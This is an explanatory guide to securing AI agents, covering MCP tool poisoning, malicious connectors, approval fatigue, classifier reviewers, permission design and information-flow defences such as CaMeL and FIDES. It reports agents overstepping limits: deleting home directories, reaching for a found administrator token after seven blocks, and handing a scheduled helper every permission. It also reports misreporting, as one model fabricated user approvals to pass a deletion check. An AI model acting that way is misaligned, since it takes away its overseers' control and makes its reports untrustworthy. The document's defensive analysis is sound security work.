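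These cases are difficult for software to catch because the actions resemble good problem-solving. Anthropic tested the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode on 52 real examples of overeager behaviour, and it let 17% through. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

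Sometimes an agent makes up the user's consent. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model got round restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed it by quoting an approval the user had never written. In another, the user had only typed "post", but Fable 5.1 told a second agent that the user had personally written the review it was about to publish. Auto mode blocked that attempt. These cases are a good reason not to rely on an agent's record of what its user approved.

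Customers have also lost data. In July 2026, several developers complained that Codex had deleted their files while running GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Matt Shumer, an AI investor, reported losing most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the agent had completed the requested task.

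OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports of deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access without automatic review or a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach). The model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

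Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which seems right for most of the deletions, since a mistake about a directory probably caused them. However, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, developers' instructions to be especially persistent made this tendency worse. A model that stopped to ask before deleting anything would have caused fewer losses. OpenAI changed Codex in August to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

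Other companies' agents have had similar accidents. Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac by including the home directory in a list of folders to remove (Willison 2025, quoting Claude's own diagnosis). Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* reports that Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour outage after one of the company's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon blamed human error, pointing to the access of the employee involved. That access made the deletion possible, but the tool's decision to delete was also a cause.

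### How a tool can influence the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A supplier writes a program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. The harness gets each tool's name, description and required details from the server and adds them to the model's input.

The model therefore processes the supplier's tool descriptions before it calls any tool. An honest supplier might use a description to tell the model to use a tool for overdue invoices, but a dishonest one could tell it to include unrelated private information in each call or to change how it uses another supplier's tool. The security firm Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning in 2025. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't require a stranger to send an email, and the text is present in every session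 where the connector is active. Most users never see the full description because products usually show them only a short name and a summary.

An update can change a tool's description, its code or both. MCP lets a connected server announce a new list of tools and leaves the harness to decide whether to ask the user for approval again. A tool that had a harmless description when the user approved it in March may have a different one by June. If the supplier runs the server, it can also change the code behind an unchanged description without any visible sign.

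### What the Model Context Protocol checks

MCP standardises how the harness and the server exchange messages. It also has an optional authorisation system for remote servers, which requires a server to check that any access token it receives was issued for that server. This makes it harder to use a token meant for one service on another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not check whether a tool's behavior matches its description. A server can label a tool as read-only, for instance, but the label is only the supplier's claim. MCP's specification tells developers to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves them to decide which servers to trust. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

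MCP's official registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain used in a server's name, which makes it harder to pose as a well-known company. The registry does not inspect the code for malicious behaviour. If a supplier says its connector "supports MCP", the furniture maker learns only that the connector is compatible, and still needs to know who wrote it, who can change it and what its credentials allow it to do.

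### Connectors that went wrong

In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a free package that let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark had not published it. The package worked normally for 15 versions, and then its author added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Anyone who had tested an earlier version would have found nothing wrong. Making the model resistant to prompt injection would not have helped either, because the package copied the email after the model had made a proper tool call.

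An honest publisher can also lose control of its software. In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to release an unauthorised version of Cline to users through the same channel as genuine updates. The furniture maker could likewise choose a reputable supplier and still receive a compromised connector.

An ordinary programming error can also make a tool dangerous. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Codex had passed the names of branches in software projects into system commands without making them safe, so someone with access to a project could have stolen other users' access tokens. OpenAI fixed the handling of the names and limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted. Like SQL injection, this type of flaw has a reliable fix. The token limits also help because they reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

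### The Binance theft

The thieves who stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 used a tampered developer tool, a fake job interview and the company's internal AI tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that these helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, Cabral reports. The company said it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October.

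Accounts of the theft differ in how much they blame AI. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who built software by describing it to an AI model. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber expert says Binance's AI tools became part of the hack, which exposed risks from fake interviews as well as failures in workplace AI security.

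The published account does not fully support the headline. The attackers spent months on the intrusion and also used a fake recruiter and a tampered download, tactics that both predate AI agents. Careless use of AI may have made their work easier, but the theft had several other steps, so it is hard to call AI the cause. Intruders have long taken over trusted internal software, such as programs that install updates on employees' laptops, to move between machines.

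The AI tool could still have made a large difference if it had access to engineers' devices that no other internal software had, but it was incidental if an ordinary administration program would have served the attackers equally well. The account also comes from Binance, the victim, which has a reason to emphasise the attackers' skill after losing billions. Whether or not the AI mattered, a company that gives an internal agent access to many employees' machines should protect it as carefully as its other administration software, even if outsiders can't send it messages.

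### Signs in logs and settings

When an agent overreaches, its own log usually contains the evidence, because the model requested the harmful action. That log may look normal if the harm comes from a malicious connector. In the postmark-mcp case, the agent's log would have shown one email to one customer, and only the mail service's records would have included the extra recipient the connector added. A reviewer therefore needs the connected services' records as well as the agent's log.

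| What the reviewer finds | More likely problem | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| After an error or refusal, the agent gets the same result another way | Overreach | Whether the user approved the second method |
| The agent uses a credential that nobody supplied for the task | Overreach | Where the agent found it, and what else it opens |
| The agent cites an approval | Possible overreach | Whether the user's own messages contain it |
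| The agent changes or deletes something the user did not name | Overreach or an honest mistake | How the agent chose the target |
| A service's records contain an action missing from the agent's log | A bad tool or stolen credentials | The connector's publisher, version and recent changes |
| The agent starts sending a tool information the task does not need | A bad tool, or an injection from elsewhere | The tool's current description beside the approved one |
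| Several agents begin behaving oddly after the same update | A bad tool | What the update changed |

Anthropic's rules for auto mode suggest other actions to search for in a long log: irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security (such as by turning off logging), using untrusted code or credentials, bypassing review, and changing things that belong to other people. A cluster of blocked actions is also worth reading. It may mean that the agent kept trying to do something the user didn't want, or only that the task needs a permission nobody thought to grant.

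The reviewer should look for three settings that make overreach more likely or more harmful: full access without a sandbox, standing instructions to persist until the task is done, and scheduled agents with more permissions than their job requires. An agent can create such a scheduled agent itself. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper to find and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. A reviewer who checked only the agent the user had set up would have missed the helper.

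For connectors, the warning signs are automatic updates, a publisher nobody can identify, and a token that permits much more than the tool's stated purpose requires. It also helps to keep a copy of each tool's approved description. If a description and the agent's behaviour changed on the same day, the reviewer can repeat the task with harmless data and without the connector. If the odd behaviour stops, the connector is the probable cause. If it continues, the reviewer should look at the emails and files the agent processed just before the behaviour began.

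## Choosing permissions and approval rules

Suppose the office manager set up the furniture maker's assistant by signing in to the firm's mail, files and bank with their own account. This was quick, but it lets the assistant do anything the manager can. To narrow that access, the firm has to decide whose identity the assistant uses, what its credentials permit and for how long, which actions need approval, and who approves them. Deciding in that order makes sense because nobody has to approve an action that the credentials already rule out.

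### Whose identity the agent uses

When an agent works in its user's signed-in session, the service can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this. In one scenario, a user asked a browser agent to summarise a page on which an attacker had planted a short note. The agent followed the note to a second page and approved a stranger's request for access to the user's account. In another, it registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The attacks worked in all 73 runs without a defence. Both actions created access that would have remained after the user closed the browser. The test service did not ask for a password or code before granting access, and a service that did would have been harder to attack this way.

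A separate account for the assistant starts with no rights, and the firm adds only those the assistant needs. The services' logs then show which actions the assistant took, and the firm can shut it out without locking out the manager. A hijacked assistant can still misuse any rights its account has, so the firm also has to limit those rights.

Copying an employee's rights to the agent's new account would waste much of this benefit. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) points out that organisations give people broad access because they assume most act in good faith, fear the consequences of misuse and work at a limited pace. An agent works much faster, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it.

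### Narrow credentials that expire

Du and colleagues distinguish three limits that a user's request may imply. A value constraint fixes a detail, such as the address an email may go to. A per-action limit caps a single action, and a total limit caps the sum or number of actions over a task. The furniture maker's €2,000 cap is a per-action limit, so the firm also needs a total limit.

Agents sometimes choose a broader permission than the job requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check blocked it. People do the same when the broad role is the easiest to find in a menu.

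Credentials should also expire. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without giving it a password. The program receives an access token, which often lasts about an hour. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months. Because an agent with one-hour access tokens may be able to keep working for that long, it is more useful to ask the supplier how long the agent can continue before someone has to sign in again than how long its access tokens last.

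The firm also has to consider credentials the agent might find. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent running a DeepSeek model tried to use an administrator's function to purge a calendar. A gate outside the model blocked it seven times. The agent reported that it had tried every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup settings file. If the gate had accepted that token, the narrow permissions on the agent's own credentials would not have prevented the purge.

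### Allow, forbid or ask

The firm can allow an action, forbid it or require approval each time. It makes sense to allow actions that are easy to undo and stay inside the firm, to forbid those the assistant never needs, and to require approval for those the firm needs but that could do serious damage. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company follows a similar principle with its own coding agents, letting everyday low-risk actions go ahead and stopping riskier ones for review.

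When people write permission rules, they tend to make the agent ask before nearly every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

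The group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the group with the model 54%, and the group with standing rules only 40%. The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, and the study doesn't establish why the rules group approved more. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, whereas the few "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without relying on anyone's attention.

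### Why people approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to approval requests after seeing many of them. In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which is more telling. They evidently do object when shown something they can judge.

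Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automatic reviewer the default. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

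People did much better in other experiments, including Yan's. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people with a conventional prompt rejected 45% of unsafe requests. The tasks and participants differed, but so did the proportion of requests that were bad, which was half in Hossain's study, seven in 18 in Yan's and one per session in Anthropic's. Real offices probably resemble Anthropic's study in this respect, because a bad request may come only once in several months.

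Some users respond to constant approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Fewer prompts with more in them

Asking for approval less often can make an agent product safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that referring more actions to a person can produce worse results, because each request makes the person more likely to approve the next one automatically.

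Cutting the number of prompts is not enough, though. Going by Anthropic's study, a reviewer who gets a handful of prompts instead of 60 might still catch only 17% of dangerous commands, up from 5%. The prompts also have to include enough information for the reviewer to make a decision. A request to run a script, for example, usually doesn't describe what the script will do.

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of adding information. Their 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four kinds of prompt.

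| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

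Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group the difference could be due to chance. The better prompts took about twice as long to read, which people can tolerate ten times a day but not two hundred. They also led people to reject slightly more of the legitimate work.

A product can also ask users to approve a whole plan, which people seem to consider more carefully than single commands. But if an agent reads a hostile email halfway through a task, its next action may have nothing to do with the plan, so approving a plan shouldn't authorize a payment that wasn't in it.

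### A confirmation policy

A developer can give the model a confirmation policy and rely on the model to ask for approval, instead of having software stop every action of a certain type. OpenAI's policy for Astra requires the agent to pause before making purchases and sending certain messages. Such a policy can cover situations that would be hard to list in software, like sharing something a customer would consider private, and it is easy to change. When testers found that OpenAI's always-on dots sometimes disclosed sensitive information without confirmation, the company revised the policy. It reports that the changes mitigated the problem in the scenarios it tested, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask.

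The weakness is that the supervised model also decides when it needs supervision. It may fail to recognise a risky action, as OpenAI's workplace tests suggested, or an injected instruction may mislead it. Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise a grant of access. On agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, seven of ten attacks still worked. When the pages were worded differently, only one of ten did. A developer who had tested only those pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

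Stronger models may follow confirmation policies much more reliably. OpenAI sent dots 16,600 hostile emails over 100 test runs, written by an automated attacker that had a copy of the confirmation policy, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such runs could still contain a successful attack. This is a strong result for a model-level defence, but it is still only a measured failure rate, and the agent can still act without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

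### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the built-in starting mode on every plan for sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

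The harness lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut blocked harmless actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

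When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that cross its boundary. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and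 stopped to ask the user three times.

The companies' own tests gave fairly low error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
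| Auto mode, real actions from Anthropic's internal use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Auto mode, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Auto-review, OpenAI's tests | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Claude Code, tested by Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
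| Codex, tested by Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

The rates of wrongly blocked actions for auto mode and Auto-review are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests that reached the reviewer, and the seven refusals in its illustration were 0.07% of all actions. Some requests that users had approved may also have deserved a refusal.

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode did far better than people at blocking dangerous commands. It blocked 937, and people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. So for routine commands, a tired person's review adds almost no protection to auto mode. A person who carefully checks a single payment may still help, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

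### Why the reviewing model makes mistakes

Yang and colleagues' results are so much worse mainly because the reviewer did not know which actions were allowed. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the agent tried to delete a colleague's and the reviewer approved it. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. A human reviewer without that information would also have had to guess.

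When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8% of the unauthorised actions and Codex's missed 20–26%. Both also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which a busy manager's instructions won't be. Even so, writing "only my own files" was more effective than using a stronger model as the reviewer. A stronger model did not reduce Codex's misses, and Claude Code's fell only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

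Developers also have to decide what information the reviewer gets. Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier so that hostile text in them cannot influence it. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. But without tool results, the classifier may be unable to check whose job the agent is trying to cancel if the agent gives only the job's number. In Yang and colleagues' common test procedure, reviewers given the limits but not the tool results missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. Auto-review does include tool results, which gives it better information but exposes it to any injection they contain.

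A reviewer may also misjudge what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had asked for and auto mode allowed. One was supposed to deploy a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. The harmful steps were inside programs that the commands started. A report on the commands' actual effects gave a reviewer enough evidence to block both.

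The reviewer may approve an action because the damage seems small, even when it has identified the action as unauthorised. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. For the furniture maker, this would be like paying an unapproved invoice because it was only for €90.

Attackers can also target the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect this type of system to offer firm guarantees. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened auto mode. A reviewer makes attacks harder because an attacker has to get past both the agent's model and the reviewer, but both are language models and may fail on the same input.

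### When permissions go stale

A permission can become dangerous once the task that required it is finished. The furniture maker might give the assistant access to its contracts for an insurance renewal in March and forget to remove that access afterwards. The mistake is easy to miss because nothing breaks when an agent has too much access.

Standing approvals accumulate in the same way. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules allowing certain commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

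Some proposed systems learn permissions from a user's past decisions, which could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A system that learned from the testers in Anthropic's study would infer that they were willing to run dangerous commands.

Permissions should end with the task or on a fixed date. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that most didn't address how users would change their rules later, although commercial products let users do this. Auto-review's override for a blocked action is a good model for exceptions because it covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse.

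Revoking an agent's access should cancel the credential at the bank or mail service itself, including any refresh token, because the credential still works if the agent is only told to stop using it. Some services continue to accept an access token until it expires, so the firm should find out how long that takes. Revoking should also stop tasks in progress, scheduled jobs and any helpers the agent has created. Someone then has to look for access the agent gave to others, such as forwarding rules, shared links and the kind of grants Hossen studied, since these may still work after the agent's own credentials are cancelled. The firm should keep the logs because it may need them to find out what happened. It can test the revocation by having the agent try a harmless action and checking that the service refuses it.

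### The furniture maker's permission table

The furniture maker in this invented example gives the assistant its own account and reviews the permissions every three months. The amounts below suit a firm with twelve employees, and a larger company would choose different ones.

| Action | Rule | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Allow | One folder of current enquiries and invoices | The assistant needs new mail, but old mail would add to a leak |
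| Read the calendar | Allow | Free and busy times only | This is enough to propose a delivery date, and it leaves out text in strangers' invitations |
| Read shared files | Allow | Price lists, drawings and quotations | No office task needs payroll or contracts |
| Save a note | Ask | No bank details; expires after 90 days | A false note could influence later sessions |
| Write a draft | Allow | Drafts folder only | Staff can delete a bad draft |
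| Send a standard acknowledgement | Allow | Fixed text, no attachment, one per sender a day | The assistant cannot add private data to it |
| Send any other mail | Ask | 30 a day | The firm cannot recall a sent email |
| Prepare a payment | Allow | Suppliers already saved at the bank | No money moves yet |
| Release a payment | Ask | €2,000 each, €5,000 a day | The firm may not get the money back |
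| Add or change a supplier's bank details | Forbid | No right to do so | A false account number is an easy way to steal a genuine payment |
| Delete files or mail, change settings, or give others access | Forbid | No right to do so | The assistant's work never requires it |

The assistant still has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The firm relies on a person to approve emails and payments, so it has to keep the number of prompts low. If the assistant drafts 20 emails a day and prepares ten payments a week, the manager has about 22 decisions a day, plus an occasional note. That seems manageable, especially since the manager would want to read most of the emails anyway.

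The manager releases payments in the bank's own app, where the assistant cannot release them. When a supplier announces a new account number, a member of staff phones the supplier on a number the firm already has, then changes the details by hand. This is slower, but suppliers change their account numbers only a few times a year.

A reviewing model could check drafts before they reach the manager, but it should not replace the manager's approval of payments. Ten careful decisions a week are unlikely to cause much fatigue, and one mistake could cost €2,000.

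### What an approval prompt must show

Suppose the manager asks for a quotation for a customer, Anna Lind, and the assistant copies part of a list of other customers' discounts into the attachment. The prompt "Send quotation.pdf to Anna Lind?" looks harmless because the recipient and file name are both right. The next table shows a better prompt, which follows Hossain and colleagues' design principles and adds a line on whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

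| Part of the prompt | What the manager sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | "Send Anna Lind a quotation for the oak table. Her price only." | The manager may have forgotten the exact limits |
| The exact action | Email to the address in her enquiry, with quotation.pdf attached | The manager can check the recipient and open the file |
| The consequence | The attachment contains material from the discount list, which covers 40 customers | Nothing in the recipient or file name reveals this |
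| The evidence | Links to the discount list and the step that copied from it | The manager can check whether the statement is true |
| Whether it can be undone | No | An irreversible action deserves more time |

A payment prompt would also need the amount, the supplier's saved account, the matching invoice and the total already paid that day.

The harness should build the approval prompt from its own record of what the agent did, because the agent's description may be wrong, and a hijacked agent may write one designed to get approval. The harness's record can also have gaps. For example, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations in their test. When the record doesn't show where a file came from, the harness should mark the origin as unknown in the prompt instead of leaving the line blank.

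The harness also has to run the same action that the user approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines coding tools that can execute a different action, even if the user was right to approve the original one. If the attachment, recipient or amount changes after the manager clicks "approve", the harness should cancel the approval and ask again.

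## Enforcing limits outside the model

The furniture maker's assistant isn't authorized to change a supplier's bank details, so the bank refuses such a request even if a stranger's email persuaded the assistant to make it. This limit works even if the model misses the attack and the manager skims the approval prompt. A reviewer can test such a limit by assuming that the model does what an attacker wants, then asking what can still go wrong. Trained resistance and probes don't help under that assumption, because they only make the model less likely to obey.

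*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes designing agents so that once they have taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees while they run on current language models, so it recommends agents that can do less.

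### Sandboxes

The assistant may write small programs, for example to add up the columns of a spreadsheet. If these run in a sandbox that contains only the spreadsheet and has no network connection, a program written under an attacker's influence can't delete the firm's files or upload them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar agent that writes code to analyse a company's databases. They find that a sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but private data can still leak through the results, which must leave the sandbox to be used. A sandbox also doesn't restrict tools that act outside it. The firm's mail and money are in online accounts, which the assistant reaches with valid credentials.

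### Where data can go

Egress limits restrict where an agent can send data. The firm could let its assistant connect only to the mail, file and bank services, which would stop uploads to an attacker's website. But the mail service delivers to any address, so the assistant could still leak data in the most obvious way, by emailing it to the attacker.

A browser agent needs a different kind of limit because it has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests, and commonly logs it. A deceived agent could therefore leak private data just by opening an address that contains it. According to AINews' *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents*, OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent index has already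 recorded it on the public web. An address created to carry one user's data should not be in that index. OpenAI can run this check without judging whether the page is trustworthy, which is much harder.

If the check finds that information from the conversation would reach a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that the same mechanism covers page visits in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, its research agent.

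Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that limited amounts of data could still leak, and that OpenAI's own developers may not all know about the check and build it into their products. Software other than the agent can also make the request. Chat services such as Slack fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a preview (Willison, 2024), so a link that the agent writes in a chat could carry data out even if the agent never opens it. Slack lets developers turn these previews off for messages from their apps.

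In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests more strictly. According to its help page, quoted by Willison (2026), an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". Even if an injection fully deceives the model, the user's data should not leak, but the user may get a false answer.

### Caps on amounts and counts

A cap limits the loss from an attack without preventing the attack. In an example from Du and colleagues, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service so often that the service stays offline, even though the agent has permission for each restart.

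Du and colleagues' RATION system sets limits for each task. Before the agent starts work, a language model extracts the explicit limits in the user's request and matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. The category supplies a list of permitted tools and normal ranges for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. Ordinary software then checks every tool call.

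RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the allowed list. When a task exceeds its normal range, RATION only pauses the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. A model that does whatever the attacker wants could make the call again, so the pauses wouldn't stop it. The blocks work even against such a model, and they account for most of the benefit. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals lowered it to 9.1%, adding the tool list to 5.9%, and adding the pauses to 1.4%.

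Attackers who knew the design did better. In the telecoms part of another benchmark, DTap, two automated attackers succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, mostly by tampering with tool descriptions. When the researchers had the software restore the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

The limits can also prevent overreach. In one test, the agent looked for a web page that no longer existed. It did something unsafe, such as probing addresses nobody had asked it to visit, in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

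### CaMeL: planning before reading

Information-flow control restricts which data can influence which actions. Software labels each piece of data and carries the label along as the data moves or combines with other data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to 1970s work on ordinary computer systems and describes the two usual labels, integrity (whether data is trusted) and confidentiality (whether it is secret).

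CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this to agents. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with tools and one without. Suppose the office manager types "Send today's deliveries to Jonas", meaning the van driver.

1. **Plan from the trusted request.** A privileged model receives the manager's request and the list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has the entries turned into a list and emails the list to Jonas.
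2. **Keep untrusted data from steering the plan.** Ordinary software runs the program. The calendar entries go to a quarantined model, which can process text but has no tools. The software stores its output under a name, such as "list". The privileged model can use that name in the program but never sees the text behind it.
3. **Check each action against the data's origin.** Before the email goes out, the software compares the labels on the recipient and the text with the firm's policy. Jonas's address came from the firm's own contacts, so the email can go. The policy could block an address that came from a stranger's invitation.

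If a stranger has put an instruction in a calendar invitation, only the quarantined model reads it. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can't add a recipient or make a payment, because the program contains no such step. The model can still change the list, so Jonas might drive a table to the wrong town.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same separation but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. A text made from two sources, x and y, gets these labels:

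readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people allowed to read both sources may read a document made from them, and anyone who could have written either source may have influenced it. The limit on readers would catch the quotation for Anna Lind that contained other customers' discounts. Anna may read the price list but not the discount list, so she may not read a quotation made from both. The software would block the email whether or not the manager noticed the problem.

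FIDES applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and may send information only to people allowed to read it. To keep the agent useful, FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only if reading it would make the model's context less trusted or more secret. The planning model can open a hidden result, but then the first rule blocks most consequential actions for the rest of the task.

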